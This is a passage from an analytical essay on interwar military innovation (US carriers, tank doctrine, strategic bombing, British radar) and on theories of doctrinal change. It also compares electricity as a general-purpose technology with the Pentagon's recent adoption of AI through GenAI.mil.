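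The RAF put more weight on morale. Hugh Trenchard, its chief from 1919 to 1930, expected bombing to wreck the enemy's industry and cause social upheaval. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* recounts that Trenchard argued against buying fighters even after he retired. The politician Stanley Baldwin gave the popular version of this view when he told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through".

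An officer in 1934 could reasonably doubt that fighters would catch many bombers. German bombers had reached London in daylight in the summer of 1917, and British fighters did little to stop them at first. By the mid-1930s the B-10 bomber was faster than the biplane fighters the US Army was still flying. Before radar, defenders usually learned of a raid too late to climb and meet it.

Airmen used the evidence selectively, though. Murray points out that by 1918 Britain had built a defence system good enough to halt the German bombing campaign. American airmen mostly dismissed the First World War as irrelevant and trusted technology to solve any remaining problem. They planned against a generic enemy with no serious air defence and no ability to adapt, and they used the American economy as their model of what to bomb.

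Exercises did little to correct these assumptions. At Fort Knox, Kentucky, in 1933, ground observers reported approaching bombers by telephone and radio, and fighters intercepted many of them. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, concluded that bombers would need protection. But exercises could test only whether fighters found the bombers, not how many they would shoot down or how many fighters the bombers' gunners would shoot down first. Chennault's colleagues still trusted the gunners, and he left the army in 1937. Exercises also could not test whether bombing would make an economy collapse.

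The navy had an easier problem in this respect. Its umpires also had to guess what a bomb would do to a ship, but the most important figure was the number of planes a carrier could launch, which anyone could count on a real deck. For bombers, the most important figure was the share that would fail to come back, which could be learned only in combat.

The air arms also had more to lose from a poor result than the navy did with the *Langley*, where it threatened only a procedure. A poor result for the bomber would have weakened the case for having an air force. Van Tol writes that the RAF had no "ethos of experimentation" and could not risk one, since its existence as a separate service depended on convincing others of the value of strategic bombing. American airmen wanted independence from the army and relied on the same argument.

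### Radar in Britain and France

In Britain, politicians made part of the correction. Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence spending from 1936, decided to buy more fighters than the RAF had requested, partly because they were cheaper and easier to build than bombers. Hugh Dowding, who led the new Fighter Command from the same year, connected a chain of radar stations to ground observers, control rooms and fighter squadrons, so that pilots got information about detected aircraft in time to use it.

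French researchers, including Pierre David, had also learned to detect aircraft by radio. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) describes why David's work produced little. Money and official interest were available, but French leaders never settled on one line of development, and officers could not fit the device into their idea of how a war would go. The effort was split among competing experiments, and some specialists left for private companies. France entered the war with radio detection but without anything comparable to the British system.

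Fighter Command defeated the German bombers in the summer of 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war. By then, Murray writes, American air doctrine had become dogma, and airmen judged that lessons others had learned through considerable losses did not apply to them. They had some reason to think so, because the B-17 flew higher than the German bombers and carried more guns.

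### Schweinfurt, 14 October 1943

The RAF had already learned that unescorted bombers could suffer heavy losses in daylight. On 18 December 1939 it sent Wellington bombers to attack German warships near Wilhelmshaven and lost 12 of the 22 that reached the area. It soon switched to bombing mainly at night, when fighters had trouble finding the bombers. Crews also had trouble finding their targets in the dark, but for more than a year the RAF relied largely on their reports to judge the results. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, compared those reports with photographs taken during the raids. Of the crews who believed they had attacked the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it.

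The Americans kept bombing by day. On 17 August 1943 their Eighth Air Force, based in England, attacked an aircraft factory at Regensburg and the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, which were a textbook target under the industrial web theory. It lost 60 of 376 B-17s. On 14 October it sent 291 B-17s back to Schweinfurt. Their escorting fighters ran short of fuel near the German border and turned back, and German fighters then attacked the bombers all the way to the target and back. The Eighth Air Force lost another 60 B-17s, about one in five, with about 600 men on board. Well over 100 more came home damaged. A full tour was 25 missions, and at that loss rate fewer than a third of crews would have survived the first five.

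The Eighth Air Force had first tried to solve the problem within its doctrine, by converting some B-17s into escorts that carried extra guns and no bombs. These escorts were too heavy to keep up with the other bombers on the way home. After October 1943, the Eighth stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without escort. Long-range P-51 fighters with extra fuel tanks began to arrive in December, and by March 1944 they were flying with the bombers to Berlin. Early that year, the Eighth's new commander, James Doolittle, let the fighters leave the bombers to hunt German fighters.

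Murray credits the school's theories, once commanders had adapted them, with a significant part in the eventual destruction of the German war economy. But the school was wrong about escorts, and it underestimated how well Germany would cope. For example, the Germans used the pause after October to move ball-bearing production out of Schweinfurt.

### Who could report a failure?

US naval officers had regular chances to say that something had not worked. Newport ran games every year, and the fleet held a major exercise, called a Fleet Problem, almost every year. According to The Tides of History, each Fleet Problem ended with a critique that usually took several days and could involve hundreds of officers. Some students told Lanning they believed there were better tactics than the ones the college taught, and he encouraged them to look.

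The reports also reached people who had no stake in the answer. The General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised the navy secretary, weighed the case for battleships against the case for carriers, and most of its members were not aviators. In the 1920s it warned against relying on "mere theories" about untried weapons. Its caution slowed the development of carriers, but it also made Moffett and Reeves produce evidence that would convince a sceptic.

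Bomber advocates mostly reported to other bomber advocates. Chennault could object, but the people who judged his objection had built their careers on the theory. In Britain, corrections tended to come from outside the bomber force, such as Inskip's on fighters and Bensusan-Butt's on bombing accuracy. The American bomber crews of 1943 reported failure after every raid, but it took two disasters, two months apart, to change the doctrine.

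### What carriers can teach about AI

*How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, by Owen Daniels, recommends building experiments around a specific opponent and place, as the US Navy did with Japan and the Pacific, and making them as realistic as possible. A war game that assumes an AI system will perform consistently is a poor guide to what it can do in combat. Someone with Moffett's political skill also has to get the bureaucracy to adopt the results. Daniels allows for luck as well, since the attack on Pearl Harbor put battleships out of action and arguably forced the navy to rely on carriers.

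The advice to choose a specific opponent has a limit, because planners may know little about the one they choose. According to van Tol, the navy knew so little about Japanese carrier aviation that its games usually gave Japan the same aircraft as the United States. Bomber theorists made a similar mistake when they modelled the enemy's economy on their own. But the navy did know that it had to cross an ocean with few bases and fight a fleet at the other end. For AI too, a precise task and realistic conditions may matter more than naming an opponent.

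Daniels also describes where the comparison fails, first because AI has a much wider range of uses. Moffett's bureau handled all of naval aviation, whereas the Pentagon's lead office for AI, when Daniels wrote, made policy and the separate services were to build most of the applications. An AI system that works in one setting may fail in another, so a successful trial shows less than the *Langley*'s deck trials did.

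Private companies also lead the development of AI, which may be the most important difference for feedback. Newport could get its figures from a bureau that bought and tested the navy's own aircraft. An armed force that uses a commercial model depends on the supplier for much of that information, and the supplier can change the model after the trials.

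## Do rivals or bureaucracies decide which doctrine an armed force adopts?

Political scientists explain cases like these in two main ways. Competitive accounts hold that a state's rivals decide its doctrine. An armed force that fights badly loses wars, so leaders copy whoever fights best or make their own officers change. Bureaucratic accounts hold that the armed force decides for itself and favours whatever protects its budget, independence and habits. The interwar evidence suggests that people inside the organization mostly choose the new doctrine, though rivals mostly affect when the change happens.

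### Copying the strongest state

Kenneth Waltz gave the standard competitive account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states from one another, so each must protect itself, and a state that falls behind in military methods risks defeat. Its leaders therefore watch the most successful power and "imitate the military innovations contrived by the country of greatest capability and ingenuity" (quoted in Kuo). Over time, armed forces should grow more alike.

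Nineteenth-century armies often copied their rivals. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes how European armies gained railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly, and the others then reorganized to do the same. A 2007 book by Resende-Santos extended Waltz's argument to Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which built modern mass armies around 1900.

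Waltz's theory has a much harder time explaining tank doctrine. Four armies could follow one another's work for twenty years, yet they built four different forces and began to converge only after Germany's victories in May 1940. Armies need a proven winner to copy, and in peacetime nobody knows who that is. An officer looking for the strongest army in 1930 would probably have chosen France's.

Copying too early can also spread mistakes. The American and Japanese navies had to undo what they had copied from Britain's early carriers.

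### When civilians take fright

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) added politicians to the argument that rivals shape doctrine. Posen compared French, British and German doctrine between the wars on three features: whether it was offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well it served the state's political aims, and how innovative it was. He argued that an armed force left alone tends to keep its doctrine. When a rival becomes dangerous, civilian leaders start to fear defeat, look closely at military plans and overrule the officers who made them. They lack the expertise to write new doctrine, so they back a "maverick" officer whose ideas the service had suppressed. The theory therefore predicts that doctrine changes most when the threat is rising, and that civilians push for the change.

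British air defence fits this account well. Germany was rearming, Inskip bought fighters that the RAF had not asked for, and Dowding had a system that could use them. German tank warfare does not fit, although Hitler can look like the civilian and Guderian like the maverick. The army wrote its combined-arms regulation in 1921, twelve years before Hitler took power, and successive chiefs of staff supported mechanization. Hitler mostly supplied money and tanks for a doctrine that already existed.

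The US carriers are the worst fit for the idea that rivals decide doctrine. Naval officers did most of the work of developing carrier doctrine in the 1920s, when Japan was a possible enemy but not an urgent one. France also fits poorly, because it had the most to fear from Germany and its politicians did intervene, but they kept military service short and resisted a professional armoured force. Fear of a rival can lead civilians to intervene without making them favour the doctrine that would beat that rival.

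### What an armed force wants for itself

Posen tested this account against organization theory, which starts from what large organizations want. *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes from a course Posen taught, explains how those wants shape doctrine. War is extremely uncertain, and most armed forces go for years without a reliable test of what they can do. A shared doctrine helps people act together when communications fail, so a force about to go to war may prefer "an agreed poor doctrine" to a late change. Attacking appeals to armed forces because it lets them carry out their own plan and disrupt the enemy's.

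Careers strengthen these preferences. A doctor or lawyer can change clients, and sometimes countries, but an officer trained for combat has only one employer, so the service's size, wealth and independence matter a great deal to its members. Secrecy helps protect that independence. The US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles, tried hard to keep details of its war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials.

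If this is right, a service should welcome better weapons for jobs it already does and resist those that change its jobs. Ideas that need two services to cooperate should do worst. When General William DePuy rewrote US Army doctrine in the 1970s, he judged that changing the army was hard enough without changing the air force too. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he more or less made a private treaty that left everything beyond a certain line on the battlefield to the air force.

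The bureaucratic explanation fits strategic bombing almost perfectly, because bombing was offensive, needed little help from armies or navies, and justified a separate service. But it wrongly predicts that battleship officers would reject carriers, which threatened to displace their own ships, and that the British army, disliking uncertainty, would keep the combined-arms methods with which it had just won a world war. Kuo's explanation, that the army abandoned those methods because it had too many commitments and too little money, fits the British case better.

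### Promotion and rivalry

Rosen argues that an armed force can change without outsiders. A service contains competing groups, and change begins when respected senior officers adopt a new theory of how to win. They then create a career path that lets young officers reach high rank while practising the new way of fighting. Those officers gain control as they rise, which takes a generation. Rosen therefore expects major innovation mainly in peacetime, with little influence from civilians or from intelligence about rivals.

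Moffett's aviators are the leading example of Rosen's theory, although even there Congress helped by reserving carrier commands for flyers. Fighter Command fits the theory badly because it took shape within a few years, against a known enemy, with a civilian minister redirecting the money. The Royal Tank Corps was a separate branch, with officers who made their careers in tanks and support from the head of the army. The army did innovate, but it adopted the wrong doctrine. This is a larger gap in the theory, which can explain why a change happens but not whether the change is any good.

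The pace of change is also in dispute. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) questions Rosen's view that militaries make small adaptations in war and major changes in peacetime. Another article in the journal reports that forces in current conflicts may adapt in cycles as short as 30 days. This doesn't refute Rosen, because a new drone tactic is a much smaller change than a new kind of navy. But a force would struggle to adapt that quickly through a promotion system that takes twenty years.

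Other scholars emphasize competition between services. In this account, when more than one service could solve a national problem, each fears losing money and importance if another solves it first, so each takes risks it would normally avoid. Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, tested this on Polaris and Trident II, two US Navy missiles launched from submarines. The navy developed both when American leaders feared that a Soviet attack could destroy the air force's nuclear weapons on land. Polaris competed directly with those weapons, and the land-based forces then became harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, the services were cooperating and the navy treated its missile as a complement to the land-based weapons, and no such improvement followed.

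This comparison is better than most in the field because the service and the problem stay much the same while the rivalry changes. But it covers only two cases, about three decades apart, and Cote found the link weaker in the second. The practical conclusion is that civilian leaders can stir up rivalry on purpose to encourage new ideas without knowing which one is right.

Rivalry between services can do harm, as it did to British carriers, which depended on the RAF for their aircraft. Competition seems to help when each service can develop its own solution to a problem, but to hurt when one service controls something another needs.

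*Operationalizing Sea Power*, a thesis on US Navy doctrine from 1946 to 2016, found that bureaucratic politics and civilian intervention influenced doctrine but did not seem to produce lasting change. The navy returned to its preferred approach when the pressure stopped. Doctrine lasted when it suited the navy's culture and leaders kept paying attention to it. If other organizations behave the same way, a safety norm imposed from outside will last only if the pressure continues or insiders come to want it.

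### Culture and the capacity to adopt

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) explains French and British doctrine by culture, meaning the beliefs officers share about what their organization is and can do. The French left feared a professional army as a threat to the republic and wanted short service for conscripts. Parliament cut that service to one year in 1928. French officers believed that soldiers with so little training could manage only slow, tightly controlled operations, so they kept to methodical battle, though officers with other beliefs might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law.

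Kier's account explains why the French army did not simply do what the German threat seemed to demand. It is less able to explain the French cavalry, which built a fast mechanized division under the same law, or the British army, which replaced the methods of 1918 within about a decade. Cultural explanations can also become circular because, as Horowitz notes, it is hard to measure whether an organization is open to a technology until it has tried to adopt it.

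Horowitz's own theory, adoption capacity, concerns how quickly an innovation spreads and who gets it. Both depend on the innovation's financial and organizational demands. The financial demand depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology has commercial uses, because commercial technology usually spreads faster. The organizational demand depends on how much the change disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens its highest-status members. The theory predicts that many countries will adopt an innovation quickly when both demands are low, leaving the first user with a short lead, and that few will manage it when both are high. Carrier warfare is an example of high demands. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent by 2018.

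Two American projects show how to apply Horowitz's theory to AI. Project Maven developed software to analyse drone video. Its methods resembled commercial image recognition, and no high-status group in the armed forces had the job of watching drone footage. The project therefore required fairly little money or organizational change, and the theory predicts easy adoption. The X-47B was a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. It was expensive and threatened the work of pilots, so the theory predicts resistance. The US military chose not to fund its production, but that decision came before Horowitz wrote, so it illustrates the theory without testing it.

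The theory fits the choice between tank doctrines poorly because it predicts little about which version of an innovation a force will adopt. Horowitz's explanation of British carriers, the Royal Navy's commitment to the battleship, is also incomplete, since the US Navy had plenty of battleship officers too. Van Tol's evidence on who controlled the aircraft better explains the difference between the two navies.

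### Markets test more often than wars

Waltz modelled his theory on economics, and the argument is simpler for companies. If a factory lowers its costs by arranging its electric motors differently, it can cut prices or invest the extra profit. Competitors must then copy the arrangement or lose customers. The better practice spreads even if nobody fully understands why it works.

Companies find out whether their choices work more often than armies do. A company sees its sales and costs every month, and it can compare itself with competitors who have made different choices in similar conditions. An army may wait twenty years for a war. Exercises are only a partial substitute, because a realistic trial of a corps would need two or three whole divisions, which is so expensive that armies almost never hold one. Truly realistic training also kills people. When war does come, it can be decided very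 quickly. Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force in a day in 1967, whereas large businesses usually take many years to destroy each other, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, so managers have time to correct a mistake.

But market competition selects practices only by their effect on sales and costs. A practice that saves money every month but causes one serious accident in ten years can look profitable for more than a hundred months before the accident. Profit also combines the effects of hundreds of practices, so managers often can't tell which ones helped.

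In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argue that organizations in the same field become more alike as they try to change. They describe three ways this happens. The first is coercion, in which a regulator, parent company or large customer demands a certain practice. The second is imitation, in which managers who don't know what works copy a firm that looks successful. The third is the influence of the professions, because managers with the same training bring the same ideas to every employer.

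Market selection and DiMaggio and Powell's theory both predict that firms will copy each other, so observing copying isn't enough to tell which is right. Under market selection, a practice spreads because its users do better, whereas in DiMaggio and Powell's theory it can spread before anyone knows whether it helps, and should spread most where results are hardest to measure. For example, a company unsure how much an AI agent should do alone might adopt the rules of a well-known competitor that may also have been guessing.

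Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, which showed that armed forces, too, often copy the form of more powerful ones even when it does not serve their interests. The interwar tank armies are again hard to reconcile with this pattern, since they faced great uncertainty and still adopted different doctrines.

### The Australian Army talks it over

In *Evolving towards military innovation* (2023), Neads, Farrell and Galbreath question whether change needs a shock or a struggle. They interviewed 17 Australian Army officers and one defence civil servant about using AI in command and control, the work of planning and directing operations. They argue that officers judge a new technology by their shared experience of earlier ones. Through debate, officers come to agree on what the technology should achieve, even if they disagree about whether it can. Leaders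 then choose projects that extend existing practice, and similar work by allies reinforces the choice. We should therefore expect new doctrine to look like the next step in an existing programme.

For these officers, the old programme was digitization. The army was on its third attempt at digital command systems, and equipping one brigade could take up to three years. It had bought battle-management software from Israel and hoped to connect it to communications equipment from an American company. Limited bandwidth delayed the software's reports of where friendly units were, so the reports could be misleading. One officer recalled a 2017 exercise in which the commander ordered the headquarters to use the system. The staff could not make it work usefully, so they used it to brief the commander and did the real work another way.

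Officers who had lived through this were wary of AI, and some asked how they could trust tools whose algorithms they did not understand. But supporters and sceptics largely agreed that faster decisions were desirable, and that commanders should set goals and let subordinates choose the methods. Early projects reflected this agreement. For example, the army hired Microsoft to develop a tool that turns spoken radio messages into text, which addressed an existing gap in its digital network. American and British plans resembled the Australian ones, and Australian documents cite them openly.

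This study is useful evidence that professional debate can narrow the range of choices without a crisis. It does not show that the resulting doctrine works, because the researchers recorded opinions before the army had much AI to use. The sample was also small, and the Australian Army helped to pay for the study. British armour fits the theory poorly, because years of debate left tank officers and infantry with incompatible expectations, and only defeats in the desert reconciled them. Professionals can also agree on a mistake, as the bomber theorists did.

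### Seven theories, four cases

| Theory | British armour | German armour | US carriers | Strategic bombing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States copy the most successful | Poor before 1940, better afterwards | Poor: the army built on its own methods | Poor: the navy dropped British deck practice | Poor: nobody had yet won a war this way |
| Threat makes civilians intervene | Poor: the all-tank brigade came before the first panzer divisions | Partial: Hitler expanded the force, but the doctrine was older | Poor: naval officers led | Partial: British ministers bought fighters, but bomber doctrine survived |
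| Organizations protect independence and familiar roles | Partial: tank officers wanted independence, but the army gave up familiar methods | Good: tanks joined a familiar method | Poor: battleship officers accepted a competitor | Good: bombing justified a separate service |
| Senior officers open a career path | Good on why it changed, silent on why it failed | Good: successive chiefs gave support | Good: aviators could rise to command | Good: bomber officers rose and defended the theory |
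| Services compete | Little bearing: the dispute was within the army | Little bearing, for the same reason | Partial: the navy feared losing its planes to a separate air force | Good: airmen wanted independence from the army |
| Culture shapes what officers think possible | Poor: the army abandoned the methods of 1918 | Good: combined arms was already the norm | Partial: a habit of war gaming offset attachment to battleships | Good: belief outlasted contrary evidence |
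| Cost and disruption limit adoption | Partial: money was short, but that did not dictate an all-tank force | Good: tanks required little change in method | Good: few navies managed it | Good: few countries could afford it |

Strategic bombing fits five of the seven theories, so it is nearly useless for choosing between them. The carriers are more informative because they fit Rosen's theory but not three of the seven.

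Harvey Sapolsky raises the possibility that each theory is right about a different period in his lecture notes, *Military Innovation* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005). On this account, services could change slowly from within while no threat was near, civilians could not wait for that once a world war approached, and rivalry between services drove change in the early Cold War. This is plausible but would be hard to disprove, because each period has only a few cases.

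Four cases are too few to rank seven theories, especially when the same countries and decades recur and scholars often chose cases that suited their argument. The cases can still refute claims that a factor is always necessary or always sufficient. The carrier case shows that an armed force can innovate without civilians forcing it to. The French case shows that a severe threat, even with civilian involvement, may not produce the doctrine the threat calls for.

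Kuo finds a preference for successful cases behind virtually all theories of military innovation, and this is a more serious problem. Successful cases can show what successes have in common, but not whether failures had it too. The British tank force, a failure, had a senior sponsor, a dedicated branch and a programme of experiments, as did the US Navy's aviators, who succeeded. An organization that sets up the same things for AI agents can expect its practice to change, but it cannot infer from the successes that the change will be good.

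## Does a general-purpose technology follow the same path as a new weapon?

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology normally changes armed forces through many separate applications, takes decades to have its main effects, and works partly by making a country's industry more productive. A new weapon has narrower effects, which come sooner. Tanks, carriers and bombers each belonged to a particular branch or service, and officers could argue about who should command them, but no one was in command of electricity. Armed forces adopted it piecemeal over about half a century, for searchlights, telephones, gun controls and many other uses.

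### Electricity in armies and navies

In the late nineteenth century many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1896 one writer predicted destructive electric rays. In 1911 an American magazine imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar and make guns obsolete.

Armed forces used electricity to light harbours against night attacks, fire guns, and send messages by telephone and wireless telegraph. Engineers gradually joined these uses into larger systems. On the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, electrical rangefinders and communications let officers direct all the heavy guns from one place, which made long-range fire practical.

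Electricity also helped factories mass-produce standardized weapons. During the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres to leave enough for arms production. During the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe reasonably count this as a military effect of electricity, but it is hard to say how much electricity contributed.

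Even the leading armed forces did not widely use the main applications of electricity until just before the First World War, more than forty years after the dynamo. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully. The delay came less from the equipment than from senior officers, who saw radio as a threat to their authority on board because a captain out of sight of land had been free to decide alone.

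Armed forces also depended on civilian industry for skills and standards. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, compared with about $100 for a civilian with similar skills. The army ran its coastal forts on direct current while commercial suppliers were moving to alternating current. Separate power systems became too expensive, so the army switched to the commercial standard. Armed forces that rely on commercial AI may likewise end up adopting their suppliers' standards, including their safety settings.

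### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Russia electrified its armed forces much less successfully than Britain did. To test whether this was because Russia was poorer or its officers were more conservative, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which spread in the same period and also disrupted warfare, but had few uses. If either were the reason, Russia should have done about as badly with submarines.

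Britain entered the First World War with good wireless communications and electrical gun control, and its radio intelligence helped it track German submarines. Russia also had impressive electrical achievements. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 its forces jammed Japanese naval radio, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. The Russian military also trained scientists, paid for research and subsidized domestic firms.

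But Russian industry imported essential parts, such as high-voltage transformers, and could not make them when the war cut off supplies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

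Russia did much better with submarines. It had 18 before the war, and its best classes matched foreign designs. In the Baltic, Russia's Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines there sank 15 in total. Russia also launched the world's first submarine minelayer, the *Krab*, in 1912. A submarine service needed a fairly small group of specialists, which Russia could train despite its weak shipbuilding industry, whereas electrification needed skilled people and reliable suppliers almost everywhere.

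Submarines also spread faster. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

The comparison makes general backwardness a less convincing explanation but does not rule it out. The army had the worst electrical failure, while the navy ran the submarines, so differences between the services may explain part of the gap. The technologies also overlapped, because submarines ran on electric batteries under water. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from industry. The evidence best supports the modest conclusion that a determined armed force can master one narrow technology without much industry behind it, but will struggle to do the same across dozens of applications.

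### From one shaft to many motors

American factories show more clearly why the benefits of electricity took so long to appear. In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine reconstructs the switch to electric power from engineers' reports of the time.

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or waterwheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

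Manufacturers began using electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms.

In the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which machines were divided into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. A department could run while the rest of the factory was idle, and architects could add wings that one long shaft could not easily have reached. Belts no longer had to pass through the holes in the floors that had helped fires spread, and many firms got cheaper fire insurance. This safety improvement was part of the building, so it did not depend on anyone remembering a rule.

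The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine and no shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could move materials overhead. The US Government Printing Office found that 13 presses with their own motors used 12% less electricity per impression than the same presses driven as a group. With only five presses running, the saving was about 42%.

These savings mattered little, because energy was usually 0.5% to 3% of production costs. The 15% increase in the printing office's output was worth far more. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

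Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how far the gains lagged behind the motors:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Steam engines' share | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 78% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 49 |
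| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, but output per hour rose only 28%. Output per hour then rose 72% over the next decade, as unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became common.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous by comparing the electric motor with the computer. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes it mainly to the cost of abandoning factories that still worked. A firm with a sound building full of shafts had little reason to demolish it, so it often just added motors. Electricity from large power stations became much cheaper after about 1914, and in the 1920s businesses invested heavily in new factories. Many had a single storey, with machines laid out so that materials moved steadily from one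 end to the other.

David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries after 1919, which suggests a common cause. Electricity is one candidate, and rising wages are another. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before. This gave employers more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Electric motors made new layouts possible, but high wages and cheap power probably influenced when firms adopted them.

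### Do these technologies narrow military gaps?

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that general-purpose technologies do more to even out the balance of power than "prestige" technologies such as space programmes. Prestige technologies cost more to start and depend more on governments. Private firms drive general-purpose technologies, so countries that are behind should find them easier to get.

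Horowitz made a similar but more conditional argument about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. If military uses of AI closely resemble commercial ones, they should spread quickly, as commercial technology usually does. A trained model also needs far less computing power to run than to train. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, could use AI to make up for a shortage of soldiers. But if the most valuable military AI has no commercial equivalent, or only the richest countries can afford to develop it, Horowitz wrote that the leading countries would benefit most.

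Ding and Dafoe reply that a country can buy a technology and still fail to adopt it. Russia could buy dynamos but could not electrify its armed forces. They expect AI to favour armed forces that can draw on many ordinary AI engineers, not just a few star researchers. If the strongest armed forces also have the best links to an industry with many such engineers, AI will reinforce their lead.

Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. A weaker country might quickly catch up at analysing drone video by buying software that does it. It could still fall further behind overall if a stronger rival applies AI to a hundred other tasks.

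The remaining disagreement is about how much local skill adoption will require. Here AI may differ from electricity in a way that favours Horowitz and Drezner. Unlike a dynamo, an AI model can help engineers install it, by writing some of the software that connects it to an army's data. That should reduce the number of specialists a country needs. It will help less with secrecy, poor data or commanders who refuse to change their methods.

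Links between industry and the armed forces can also change faster than industry itself. In 2018, Horowitz cited DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory, as an example of a company that refused to work with armed forces. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini models were available across the US Defense Department.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews a later book in which Ding applies a similar argument to national economies. Drezner accepts that long delays are plausible, but objects that the theory gives no way to identify a general-purpose technology in advance and leaves out politics. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the theory. Few politicians will fund a reorganization whose benefits may arrive thirty years later, especially if officers or workers stand to lose from it now.

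### GenAI.mil and the long delay

The breakthroughs behind current AI came in the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. A software company can now release a new model to millions of people in days, and the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, reached 1.5 million users in six months. Whether this speed counts against a long delay depends on what those users are doing. Access to a system doesn't guarantee use, and neither guarantees reorganization, which means changing the institution's jobs, procedures or chain of command to take advantage of the system.

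Access has come quickly compared with electricity, but it took longer than a few days. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in late August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. The public had been using ChatGPT since November 2022. Access is still incomplete, because officials plan to extend such models to more of the department's secret and top-secret networks.

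The usage figures are impressive but inconsistent. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which is probably wrong. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform. About 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Mazol used the starting figure of 80,000 for everyone in the department who was using generative AI in early 2025, mostly through in-house tools, before GenAI.mil existed.

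The total had already reached almost 1.7 million by the start of July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Either growth slowed over the summer or Mazol was using an old number. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) suggests the number was old, because only two days after Mazol spoke it reported more users in a single week than Mazol's total. By any of these counts, more than half the workforce tried the platform within ten months.

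Some of this use resembles the first electric motors, which turned the old shafts. For example, Pentagon officials say they use AI to generate reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). AI may make these reports quicker to write, but the department still owes Congress the same reports. Staff had also built 100,000 AI agents by April. That shows widespread experimenting, but not how many agents are still used or whether they have changed how an office works.

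There is little evidence of reorganization. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, describing a team that is streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping their workflows. That sounds like an early stage, since an office usually maps its work before redesigning it. Stanley also warned that the department did not have enough computing capacity to put AI into everything.

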